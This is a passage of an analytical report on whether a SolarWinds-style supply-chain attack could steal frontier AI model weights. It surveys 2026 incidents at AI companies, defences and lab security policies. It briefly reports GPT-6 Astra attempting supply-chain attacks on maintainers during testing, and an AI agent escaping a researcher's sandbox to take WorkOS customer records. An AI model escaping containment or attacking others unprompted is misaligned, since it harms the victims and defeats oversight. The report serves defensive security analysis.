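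The SVR collected this kind of material from its victims: email, documents and source code. The insights can be very valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A state with plenty of computing power but weaker methods might even prefer the insights to the weights, since it could use the insights in every model it trained afterwards.

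### How big was the SolarWinds operation?

Brad Smith of Microsoft gave the best-known estimate of the effort behind the attack. He told senators that it had probably taken "at least a thousand" skilled people, according to Route Fifty's *At least 1,000 engineers worked on supply chain hack, tech exec says* (2021). In a television interview that month, reported by RFE/RL, he explained that Microsoft had looked at everything it saw and asked how many engineers had "probably worked on these attacks".

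Smith therefore inferred his number from the traces the attackers left, without knowing how many people the SVR had employed. Microsoft also had some interest in a high number, because a breach is less embarrassing when the adversary is enormous. In a Reuters story about the same interview, Heath put the number at "hundreds", without giving a separate basis for it.

The code alone does not seem to require so many people. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Smith said the attackers had rewritten about 4,000 of the millions of lines in Orion. A small team could write that much in a few months, even if it imitated Orion's programmers as carefully as the SVR did.

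Working inside the victims' networks took more labour, but perhaps not a thousand people's worth. If the attackers spent three hours a week on each of 100 victims, a guess based on Mandia's account of their brief visits to FireEye's network, the work would take 300 hours a week, or about eight full-time people. This estimate assumes that FireEye was typical and omits much of the work, including preparing a separate loader for each machine, renting the servers, choosing the targets and reading the stolen email. Still, a team of dozens or a few hundred seems at least as plausible as one of a thousand.

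With 1,000 people, the operation would be close to RAND's OC5 class, a top-priority effort that even the most capable states rarely mount, while with 100 it would be OC4, which those states can run more than 100 times a year. Both classes score 5 for attacks through services and equipment, so the headcount barely changes a lab's chance of keeping such attackers out of its network. It matters more once attackers are inside, because RAND designed SL4 to stop most OC4 operations but not OC5.

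In both classes, state agencies reuse tools, servers and stolen access from one operation to the next. As RAND points out, each attack therefore costs them much less than it would if they built everything from scratch.

### Is AI making such operations cheaper?

AI models have become much better at the hands-on part of hacking. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Specialists had reviewed the security of its design, and AISI had not planted a way in.

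GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs without human help. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Eight months earlier, in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier AISI network, in three of ten attempts.

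At $50 per network break-in, an attacker could try all 18,000 customers who downloaded the backdoored Orion for $900,000, which is within the budget of RAND's OC3. The SVR had to limit itself to fewer than 100 victims, partly because skilled people had to work on each one by hand.

But the SVR was limited by the risk of discovery as well as by labour. Each additional victim raised that risk, and the attackers spent much of their effort on staying hidden. The AISI test shows little about how well an AI model can avoid discovery, because no security team was defending the network and a setup error gave the model a head start.

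Other tests suggest that the hardest targets are still difficult for AI models. The security company Irregular tested models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

AI could also help attackers with the supplier's side of an operation. OpenAI has a "Critical" risk level for models that can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach this level, and that it attempted supply-chain attacks on open-source maintainers during testing. Attempting such an attack is much easier than the SVR's long, careful work inside SolarWinds.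 An AI model could read stolen source code far faster than a person, but the attackers would still have to wait for the supplier to release an update and for customers to install it.

#### Who can use these models?

AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. Attackers would need to get around the safeguards or use an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking, and later measured a smaller gap. If the 2025 gap applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, attackers would have an open-weight equivalent by about October 2027. But AISI has warned that its measurements do not predict how fast open-weight models will match the most recent advances.

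Stealing a frontier model would be faster than building one. Someone who stole the weights of a model like GPT-6.2 Astra could run it without the developer's safeguards and use it to break into other companies, including other labs.

#### What has happened outside the tests?

According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), Britain's NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency said that AI was reducing attackers' costs, partly through cheap open models, but that none of the weaknesses they used were new. So far this looks like more attacks of familiar kinds, mostly on organisations that neglect basic security, and it is not evidence that AI has made a SolarWinds-style operation cheap.

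AI also helps defenders. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that it helps software makers find and fix flaws faster than before, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Such fixes remove accidental flaws that attackers could use to break into a supplier, but they would not remove a deliberate backdoor like SUNBURST. AI could also make it easier to search finished programs for backdoors, which required FireEye's specialists in 2020.

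Dave Chismon, one of Horne's senior colleagues, expects attackers to benefit more from AI for now because they can use it more freely than defenders can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). This seems right for stealing weights in particular. A criminal can let an AI agent make mistakes on someone else's network, while a lab that gives an agent control of its own security systems risks breaking them or creating another route to the weights.

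### Are labs easier or harder targets than agencies?

The best reason to think labs are easier to break into is that their most valuable asset is online. Agencies keep their classified networks air-gapped, meaning disconnected from outside networks. RAND estimates that a standard state operation has only a 20–40% chance of getting into an air-gapped network digitally. Air gaps aren't perfect, and one expert told RAND that classified networks had about 300 unintended communications a year. But a lab that sells access to its best model cannot air-gap every copy. RAND concluded in 2024 that it was "currently not feasible" to protect internet-connected models from the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take around five years to develop and introduce.

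Labs also make an attacker's work easier because their researchers want to try new code quickly, and much of that code comes from outside the company. Agencies can draw on government vetting and counter-intelligence, but companies may need the government's help to reach that standard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies may not be able to achieve some of the strictest protections for research insights without that help.

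On the other hand, a lab has a much simpler thing to protect. The agencies had to defend thousands of mailboxes that staff opened all day, and some collected too little data to tell what had happened. A lab can concentrate on a limited number of machines and watch for large amounts of data leaving them. As a young company, it can also design its systems around that task, without decades of old equipment to support. The SVR needed only one badly protected account to get something useful from an agency, but at a lab such an account might yield only chat messages and code.

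These advantages depend on each lab's choices. If the ordinary staff login system gives access to the storage that holds the weights, a SolarWinds-style operation could reach them much as it reached agency email, and the attackers' main remaining problem would be the size of the files. If the weights are on separate systems with their own logins and very little outside software, the same operation would probably get only the lab's email and research ideas. The attackers would then need a second way in, such as an insider or a corrupted component in the program that runs the model.

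## What have supply-chain attacks on AI companies shown so far?

Between November 2025 and October 2026, attackers used suppliers to get into several AI companies or steal data about them. Malicious code ran inside OpenAI twice. None of the frontier labs in these cases has reported losing model weights. Most of the attackers seem to have wanted logins they could use or sell quickly. The cases are therefore good evidence that a lab can end up running an attacker's code, but weak evidence of how it would cope with an intruder as patient as the SVR.

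Most of these attacks went through open-source packages, free code that programmers build into their own software. Programmers download them from public registries, mainly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, and automated tools often fetch the newest version without anyone looking at it. An attacker who takes over a package maintainer's account can publish a malicious version and have it running at many companies within hours.

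### Malware in OpenAI's signing process

Axios is a JavaScript package that programs use to exchange data over the web. Programmers download it more than 100 million times a week, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*. On 31 March 2026, hackers who had taken over a lead maintainer's npm account published two versions of Axios containing a program that lets an outsider control the machine it runs on. The malicious versions were online for three hours before the Axios team discovered and removed them, CPO Magazine reported.

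In that time, one of OpenAI's automated workflows downloaded and ran a malicious version. The workflow was used in signing OpenAI's Mac programs, including the ChatGPT app and the coding tool Codex, and had access to the signing certificate. Anyone who steals this certificate and its secret key can sign programs as OpenAI. The attackers' code therefore ran at almost the same stage of production as SUNSPOT had at SolarWinds.

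OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), published ten days later, concludes that the malware probably did not obtain the certificate, citing, among other reasons, when the malware ran and when the workflow loaded the certificate. OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway and hired an outside forensics firm. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had accessed user data, compromised its systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. "Systems" must mean something narrower than usual here, since the malware did run in a signing workflow.

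OpenAI blamed a configuration mistake. The workflow identified one of its components by a label that can later point to different code, rather than by a fingerprint of one exact version. It also set no minimum age for new packages, so it accepted one that was only hours old.

Security experts attribute the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group known mainly for stealing cryptocurrency. Microsoft (2026) blames a group it calls Sapphire Sleet, which it also links to a June attack on more than 140 packages belonging to Mastra, a framework for building AI agents. Those attackers had also taken over a maintainer's account. There is no public evidence that the March attackers were targeting OpenAI. The security company Huntress found 135 compromised machines, and anyone who installed a malicious version of Axios could have been a victim.

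### The TanStack worm

Six weeks later, a similar attack reached OpenAI again through TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages for building websites. According to Tom's Hardware, the security company Aikido warned that malicious versions of the packages had begun to appear at around 19:20 UTC on 11 May 2026. They were part of a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud, which used a worm, a program that spreads by itself, to steal logins from developers' machines. Infected versions of other companies' packages soon followed.

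The malware ran on two OpenAI employees' computers. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the attackers got into some of the internal code repositories those employees could use and took "limited credential material". OpenAI does not say how it identified the activity or how long that took. It found no evidence that the attackers had reached customer data, production systems or intellectual property, or had used the stolen credentials.

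The same repositories held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its programs for Windows, Macs, iPhones and Android. OpenAI does not say clearly whether the attackers took any of them, but it replaced them all and told Mac users to update their apps by 12 June. The update deadline after the Axios attack had been 8 May, three days before the TanStack attack began.

After the Axios attack, OpenAI began introducing new protections in phases, including a minimum age for packages. A second attack of the same kind succeeded six weeks later because the two employees' computers did not yet have the settings that would have blocked the download. Six weeks is a short time to change how every developer's computer at a large company fetches code.

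#### Mistral's own packages

The worm also reached Mistral, a French company that trains its own models and publishes packages that let customers' programs use those models. After the worm infected one developer's device, malicious versions of the packages appeared on npm at 22:45 UTC on 11 May, less than three and a half hours after the first TanStack versions. They stayed online until 01:53 the next morning, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-44735 · Npm · @Mistralai/Mistralai+2* (2026). A malicious version was also available on PyPI for about three hours.

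In its advisory, Mistral (2026) explains that the worm's npm packages were harmless because they tried to run a file that did not exist. The PyPI version worked only on Linux, where it searched for passwords and keys as soon as a program loaded it. Mistral's investigation found no effect on its infrastructure, but the company has not said how many customers installed the working version.

### Could a lab's own software become the next Orion?

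For three hours, Mistral passed an attacker's code on to its own customers, as SolarWinds had. An attacker could have used OpenAI's signing certificates to do something similar on a larger scale. Codex can read and change source code and run commands on a programmer's computer, so a backdoored version would give an attacker valuable access at every company that used it.

On a Mac, an attacker with a stolen certificate would also need Apple to "notarize" the malicious program, which means scanning it for malware and approving it. After the Axios attack, OpenAI worked with Apple to block new notarizations under the old certificate, so macOS would by default refuse to open a fake app signed with it. OpenAI kept the certificate valid until 8 May because revoking it at once could have stopped people from installing its genuine apps, but promised to revoke it sooner if it saw signs of misuse.

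The attacker would also have to get the program to users. OpenAI warned its customers about installers sent by email or offered in adverts, but these would fool only some customers. To match SUNBURST's reach, an attacker would have to obtain a lab's signing certificate and break into its update server, or change the program before the lab signed it. The SVR used the second method, and the Axios malware ran close to where an attacker could try it.

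OpenAI reviewed every notarization made with the old certificate and found no unexpected ones. This is a good way to catch someone using a stolen certificate, but it would not catch a backdoor like SUNBURST, which would go through notarization as part of a normal release. OpenAI also reported checking its published software for unauthorised changes, but did not say what it compared the software with.

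### From a security scanner to Anthropic's unreleased model

LiteLLM is an open-source tool that lets a program use more than 100 AI models through a single format. Attackers have compromised it twice, and the first attack affected at least three frontier labs.

The attack on LiteLLM began with another open-source tool, Trivy, which searches software for security flaws. A criminal group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy on 19 March 2026. LiteLLM ran Trivy automatically in its security checks and believes the attackers used this to steal the credentials for publishing its packages. On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI that searched for cloud keys, passwords and other logins and sent them to a fake LiteLLM domain. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), PyPI blocked the packages after about 40 minutes.

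As with Orion, the malicious code was only in the version users received, not in the stored source code. But LiteLLM's source code is public, so outsiders could compare the two.

TeamPCP boasted on the messaging app Telegram that morning about a large supply-chain attack and hinted at the target, according to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. A researcher watching the channel passed the hint on, and another worked out that it meant LiteLLM and published the details within hours.

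#### Mercor

One victim was Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data and test models for AI labs, and so knows something about how several competing labs train their models. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that the breach may have exposed training methods, that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating, and that Meta had paused its work with Mercor. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) also reported the pause.

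OpenAI kept working with Mercor. It told reporters that the breach did not affect its users' data, but it was still checking whether the attackers had exposed its own datasets, according to Benzinga. Mercor would not say whether the attackers had taken any customer data (TechInformed). If the attackers got the labs' training methods, they obtained the kind of research insights that are harder to protect than model weights without breaking into the labs themselves.

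#### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release because of its hacking abilities. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a small group in a private online chat started using it the same day. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group combined this person's login with details from the Mercor breach to work out where to find the model.

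The March compromise of a security scanner therefore helped outsiders find an unreleased model at a different company less than three weeks later. The contractor's login probably mattered more than the Mercor details, because knowing where a model is does not normally let anyone use it.

The group was still using the model when the story came out about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access", so it may have learned of the access from journalists. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's systems or affected its own core systems. No public account suggests that the group copied the model's weights, but Anthropic's limits on who could use the model had failed for about two weeks.

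#### The second LiteLLM attack

In May 2026, LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to a tool it used to run AI agents. It noticed and removed the file but did not cancel the key. In October an attacker used the key to take control of all of LiteLLM's repositories, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. The attacker then published a malicious version of LiteLLM on PyPI, where it stayed for about two hours. This time there was also a malicious version for Docker, a system for packaging programs with everything they need to run (Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*).

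The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the compromised PyPI version of LiteLLM. That is more than twice the number of customers that downloaded the backdoored Orion over several months, though a single company's systems can download a package many times. The malware ran whenever Python started, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models the logins gave access to.

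Security companies use the term "LLMjacking" when criminals run AI models on a victim's account and leave the victim with the bill. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from this attack.

### Companies that hold the labs' data

Some attackers took what they wanted from another company that already held it, without having to get malicious code into a lab or its software. In November 2025 someone broke into Mixpanel, which OpenAI used to analyse use of its developer website. Mixpanel detected a text-message phishing campaign on 8 November, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI data may have been exposed after a cyberattack*. Mixpanel gave OpenAI a copy of the stolen data on 25 November, and OpenAI told the public the next day.

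The data included users' names, email addresses and rough locations. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) states that the attacker did not get any chats, passwords, payment details or API keys, the codes that let a program use OpenAI's models. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned that criminals could use the information for phishing. A spy service could do the same, for instance by sending a developer a convincing message that seemed to come from OpenAI. Three weeks later OpenAI clarified that some ChatGPT users were affected too, so a company's first account of a breach may be incomplete.

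WorkOS provides login systems for other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic (Antipov's *Компания, которая охраняет вход для OpenAI и Anthropic, сама пустила хакера* (2026)). In October 2026 an intruder took customer records from one of its internal sales tools. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) identifies the intruder as a security researcher's AI agent that had escaped from its test environment. The agent first got in on 25 October, and WorkOS noticed five days later, when the agent started retrieving records in bulk (Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026)). There is no public evidence that the agent took OpenAI's or Anthropic's data or reached the login service, which would have been far more useful to an attacker than the customer records.

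#### Stolen weights at Fireworks AI

The incident closest to a theft of model weights happened at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026, the company discovered that criminals were using its internal credentials. On 24 October, attackers got into its development machines through the cloud company that hosted them, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). The attackers reached billing records, datasets and other AI-related data.

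That data included unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers, according to the summary of the company's bulletin in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) also lists weights among the affected data. Neither account names the customers or gives the size of the models, and the attackers may have had access to the weights without copying complete files. There was no sign that customers' prompts or the models' answers had leaked.

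These were probably not frontier models, which developers have strong reasons to keep on fewer, better-guarded systems. But the attackers reached the weights through a supplier's supplier. They seem to have been looking for computing power to resell, and attackers looking for weights might have taken more.

Fireworks' customers suffered too. Cursor, a coding tool since bought by SpaceX, the parent company of the AI lab xAI, had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents. Some of those records contained passwords or keys that nobody had removed. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that this led to a tampered version of an extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in Cursor's copy of an extension marketplace. An attacker can therefore corrupt software that carries a lab's name without breaking into the lab.

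### How do these attacks compare with Orion?

The biggest difference is how long the malicious code was available.

| Malicious software | Time available |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | About 40 minutes |
| LiteLLM on PyPI, October 2026 | About 2 hours |
| Axios, March 2026 | About 3 hours |
| Mistral's npm packages, May 2026 | 3 hours and 8 minutes |
| Orion, 2020 | 262 days before anyone recognised the backdoor |

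Part of the explanation is that public packages are easier to inspect. Anyone can download a new version from npm or PyPI and read it, and security companies constantly scan the registries for malware. Orion went only to customers, and FireEye's specialists had to decompile it before they could read the code.

But the attackers who compromised LiteLLM and Axios behaved very differently from those behind SolarWinds. They published to everyone at once, and their malware began stealing logins as soon as it ran. SUNBURST waited, checked for security tools, and shut itself down on almost every network it reached. The LiteLLM and Axios attackers had little reason to be so careful, because a thief who wants cloud logins can collect thousands in an hour and loses little if the package is removed by the evening.

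If the attribution to North Korea is right, the Axios attack shows that state hackers can be conspicuous too, but the group responsible mostly steals money. An intelligence service that wanted one lab's model weights would have strong reason to stay hidden, as the SVR did, and registry scanners would be much less likely to detect a package that stayed inactive everywhere else.

The public record is also biased towards attacks that were discovered. A list of supply-chain attacks on US agencies compiled in November 2020 would have omitted the Orion backdoor, which had been on customers' servers for eight months. A similar operation against an AI lab today would also be missing from the record. The absence of a known case is therefore weak evidence that none has happened, especially as most public information about these incidents comes from the companies themselves.

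A supply-chain attack can remain dangerous even when the malicious package is found quickly. In August 2026 two security companies reported that the March LiteLLM attack had exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Cisco and Samsung. That number seems high for a 40-minute attack, and some of the credentials may have come from TeamPCP's other attacks. A researcher who tested some of the keys found they still worked, according to TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data*. A spy service could use such a key months later to enter a network quietly.

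## Which defences would have stopped it, and do the labs have them?

Blocking the Orion server's outgoing traffic or keeping the server off the internet altogether, both ordinary defences, would have made SUNBURST useless on a customer's network. Rebuilding Orion independently from its source code could have exposed the backdoor before SolarWinds shipped it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use some defences of this kind, and security staff from frontier labs have helped draft a much stricter standard. But none of the three companies has publicly and unconditionally committed to keeping out an intelligence service like the SVR.

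### Testing each defence against Orion

The attackers had to change Orion before SolarWinds signed it, wait for customers to install it, exchange messages with the backdoor, and then gain access to the agencies' email. A defence that blocked any one of these steps would have stopped the attack through Orion.

| Defence | Link it would have cut | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Checking signatures | None | SolarWinds signed the backdoor itself |
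| Reproducible builds | From reviewed source code to signed program | Customers cannot do it without the source code |
| Testing before installation | From delivery to use, if the test was long and realistic | A backdoor can wait longer or recognise a test |
| Delaying updates | None, at any practical delay | Customers go without security fixes |
| Blocking outgoing traffic | From the backdoor to its operators | Some software has to contact its maker |
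| Air gap | From the backdoor to its operators | People can carry data across it |

Checking signatures is still worthwhile, because it forces attackers to reach the supplier's build process or signing key.

#### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if compiling the same source code always produces exactly the same file. Many builds are not, often because the compiler inserts details such as the time. A supplier that makes its builds reproducible can compile each release on two separate servers and compare the results. SUNSPOT swapped a source file on the build server, so a clean second server would have produced a different program. To avoid detection, the attackers would have had to take over both servers, which is harder but possible for intruders with administrator rights and many months to work.

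A lab cannot check a commercial product like Orion against its source code, but it can check open-source packages this way. The check would have caught the malicious versions of LiteLLM in March 2026, because the added code was missing from the public source. It does not help if attackers change the source itself, as the person who took control of LiteLLM's repositories that October was able to do.

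#### Testing and delay

A tester could have got past SUNBURST's two-week wait by running the test for a month or moving the computer's clock forward. The test machine would also have needed to look like an ordinary business server to pass the backdoor's other checks. Traffic recorded on a separate device would then have shown Orion looking up names under avsvmcloud.com, a domain it had no reason to contact.

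A careful customer could therefore have found SUNBURST by testing. But attackers who wanted one lab's weights could write a backdoor that waited six months, or that started only on a network with that lab's internal name. It would do nothing unusual in a test, so the lab would have to find it by reading the program's code.

Waiting before installing updates works well against the package attacks of 2026. The malicious versions of Axios were online for three hours, so a company that accepted only packages at least a week old would have avoided them. An Orion customer would have had to wait 262 days to avoid the compromised update. That would have left it without almost nine months of security fixes, and attackers often use flaws that a supplier has already fixed.

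Delaying updates also relies on someone else finding the problem in the meantime. Security companies scan public packages without installing them, but FireEye found SUNBURST because the attackers had used it against the company. If every Orion customer had waited to install the update, the backdoor might have become active later.

#### Cutting the connection

CISA confirmed that blocking an Orion server's outgoing connections neutralised SUNBURST. To stop its first signals as well, customers would have had to restrict DNS, for example by letting the server look up only approved names.

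This is much harder for software that has to stay connected to its maker's servers, such as endpoint security products. Attackers who had broken into the maker might be able to send their commands through that connection, and the lab's firewall would allow the traffic because it was going to an approved address.

An air gap disconnects a system from the internet entirely. This would have caused little disruption for an Orion server, but it would cause much more for a lab, whose customers and researchers depend on the internet.

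### What do the classified networks prove?

No agency has reported that the SVR reached a classified network in this operation. This is weak evidence that air gaps work, because the SVR was getting valuable material from unclassified email and may not have tried to go further, and the government might not announce a classified breach if it found one.

Attackers have got malware across air gaps before. In 2008 a worm called agent.btz spread from an infected USB drive to US military networks, including classified ones. The deputy defence secretary, William Lynn, disclosed the breach two years later. Stuxnet, a worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, reached isolated control systems at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, probably also on USB drives, and damaged the centrifuges there.

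Stuxnet could work without sending anything back because its makers wanted sabotage, but someone stealing model weights has to get terabytes out. Two terabytes of weights would fit on a drive smaller than a phone. Insiders carried out the best-known large thefts from classified US networks. Chelsea Manning copied hundreds of thousands of documents onto discs and memory cards, and Edward Snowden took a very large number of files from the NSA.

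An air gap would probably not make theft impossible, but it would force the attackers to find an insider or get physical access. In the SolarWinds operation, by contrast, the SVR does not seem to have needed anyone inside the agencies.

### The SL5 draft standard

The most detailed public plan for resisting attackers like the SVR comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what a lab would need to reach RAND's highest security level. The task force consulted security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre companies. They thank OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, among others, but note that this does not imply endorsement.

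The draft is mainly for a lab whose models are close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a model to be worth more for internal research than for customer revenue. This matters because the network they describe has no outside connections and no systems that the public can reach. A lab could keep its newest internal model there, but it would have to protect the models it sells online another way.

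The main protections are:

- **An air-gapped network** for developing, training and using the protected models. It can cover several sites, joined by encrypted links. Each link must pass through at least two encryption devices from different makers, so that a flaw in one maker's product does not expose the traffic.
- **Weight enclaves**, isolated sections of that network that hold the weights and the machines that use them directly. Each enclave is in a single facility and has no direct network connection to any other.
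- **Approved code only.** An enclave runs nothing that has not passed testing and received a cryptographic signature. Researchers cannot write and run code interactively inside it.
- **A physical bandwidth limit.** Hardware at the enclave's boundary caps how much data can leave each second. Staff have to move anything larger on encrypted drives.

Outside the enclaves but still behind the air gap, looser rules let AI models write and run experiments that nobody has fully reviewed, as long as they do so in confined environments with few privileges.

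If a backdoor like SUNBURST were hidden in a program that a lab wanted to use in an enclave, the lab's tests might miss it, and the lab would then approve and sign the program, much as SolarWinds did. But the backdoor could not look up a domain name, so its operators could not send it instructions. If they had programmed it in advance to steal the weights, it would have to send them slowly through the enclave's boundary, and someone would still have to get them across the air gap. The slow boundary and the air gap are the most useful protections against an Orion-style attack because they still work after the malicious code is inside.

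#### The rules for suppliers

The draft is less developed on suppliers. For most supplier controls, Thiergart and colleagues tell labs to follow NIST's guidance on supply-chain risk. Under that guidance, a lab would keep a list of its suppliers ranked by importance, assess them continuously, use more than one supplier where it can, and require them to pass the same rules on to their own suppliers. If no supplier of a critical component is trustworthy enough, the lab should have a custom version made and keep the source code, build scripts and tests needed to maintain it.

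The draft adds detail mostly about hardware. It recommends that labs look for counterfeit parts, inspect components with techniques such as X-rays, and test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. NIST's underlying text tells organisations to assess products before each update and mentions backdoors, but the draft's added guidance on this rule covers only AI chips. The draft does not require reproducible builds.

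The gap may be temporary. The March 2026 draft is a first version that covers only things a lab has to plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips, and later versions will add many ordinary controls from existing government standards. It was reasonable to leave software checks for later because they don't take years to arrange. Still, a lab that followed only this draft would have detailed instructions for spotting a counterfeit chip but very few for spotting a backdoored update.

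The draft also relies on a supplier's signature to protect AI chips in an enclave. The chips must accept only firmware (the built-in software that controls a device) signed by their manufacturer, which stops an intruder at the lab from replacing it. But if attackers got into the manufacturer's build server, as the SVR did at SolarWinds, the backdoored firmware would have a valid signature. According to the draft, an attacker who can change the firmware can turn off the chip's other protections.

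The draft deals with this problem for encryption devices by requiring two makers. A lab cannot easily do the same with AI chips, because few companies make them. The air gap and the bandwidth limit would still work, since they do not depend on the chips.

#### Training data as a supply chain

Labs also take in enormous amounts of outside data, and attackers could plant text in it that changes how a model behaves. The draft treats this data much like a supplier's component. It must stay in a separate staging area until it passes automated screening, and people review what the screening flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers, but they require labs to use it and to invest in improving it.

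### How low would the bandwidth limit have to be?

The draft leaves the size of the limit open, but the SolarWinds timeline gives an idea of what it would take. Suppose that intruders had the same 262 days, or about 22.6 million seconds, to copy a two-terabyte model:

16,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 22,636,800 seconds ≈ 707,000 bits per second

They could copy the whole model at about 0.7 megabits per second, far slower than an ordinary home internet connection, so the limit would have to be much lower than that. A limit of about 51 kilobits per second, roughly the speed of a 1990s dial-up modem, would make the theft take ten years, by which time the model would probably be worth little.

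Even this limit may be too high, because a thief can shrink the files. Rounding 16-bit numbers to 4 bits would cut the files to a quarter of their size, and the ten-year limit would then be about 13 kilobits per second. If several enclaves held copies of the same model, the attackers could take a different part from each, so the lab would have to divide the limit among the enclaves.

Such a low limit would also slow down legitimate work. Language models write in tokens, which average about four characters of English, or 32 bits of plain text. At 13 kilobits per second, an enclave could send out about 400 tokens a second, enough for eight AI agents that each write 50 tokens a second. Compressing the text might raise that to a few dozen agents, but a lab that uses AI for its research may want to run thousands.

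Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to send less data out of the enclave. The lab could keep a model's intermediate reasoning inside and release only its final answer, or combine many results into one. The protected model could also write only a high-level plan for a less capable model outside to carry out. If the lab accepted a shorter theft time of two years, the limit could be five times higher.

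None of this would work for a model that serves the public. If a lab's servers are writing a million replies at once, at 50 tokens a second each, they send out about 1.6 gigabits of text per second. A limit high enough to allow that traffic would also let a thief take two terabytes in less than three hours.

One possible defence is to check the content of outgoing data as well as its volume. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype that checks whether a model's output came from a particular set of weights. The prototype is meant to detect tampering with the company's models, but a similar check could make it harder to disguise stolen weights as answers to customers, because the disguised data would not match what the model would have written.

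### Do the labs claim to resist states?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, commits the company to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. In an earlier version of the policy, the test for ASL-3 security was whether model weights were "highly protected against non-state attackers". In May 2025 Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the standard. The standard therefore does not cover the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

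The 2026 policy includes an industry-wide recommendation that any developer whose models can automate AI research should be able to make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by the most capable states, could cause catastrophic harm by stealing those models. Anthropic expects this to require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendation unilaterally.

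SL4 may also be too low for a model that could automate AI research, since such a model might justify a state's top-priority operation, which SL4 is not meant to stop. The policy allows for stronger security if the likely attackers require it, but it does not mention SL5.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) is more demanding than its predecessor. It introduced a standard called Security Level 2+ for models that people could misuse to cause severe harm. A review of the framework, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes this standard as RAND's SL2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, but mentions none against states.

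Google DeepMind can also go ahead with a model that has less than the recommended security if it judges the existing level adequate, for instance because it matches what others apply to similar models. The same exception applies to models that could greatly speed up AI research. This is partly reasonable, because strong security at one lab achieves less if a spy can steal an equally good model from another. But if every lab used this rule, each could cite the others' weak security to justify its own.

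OpenAI does not specify whether the security measures in its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* are meant to stop criminals, states or both. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of an earlier OpenAI policy, had asked the company to specify which attackers it did and did not plan to resist. Without this information, outsiders cannot compare OpenAI's security with RAND's levels or the other labs' standards.

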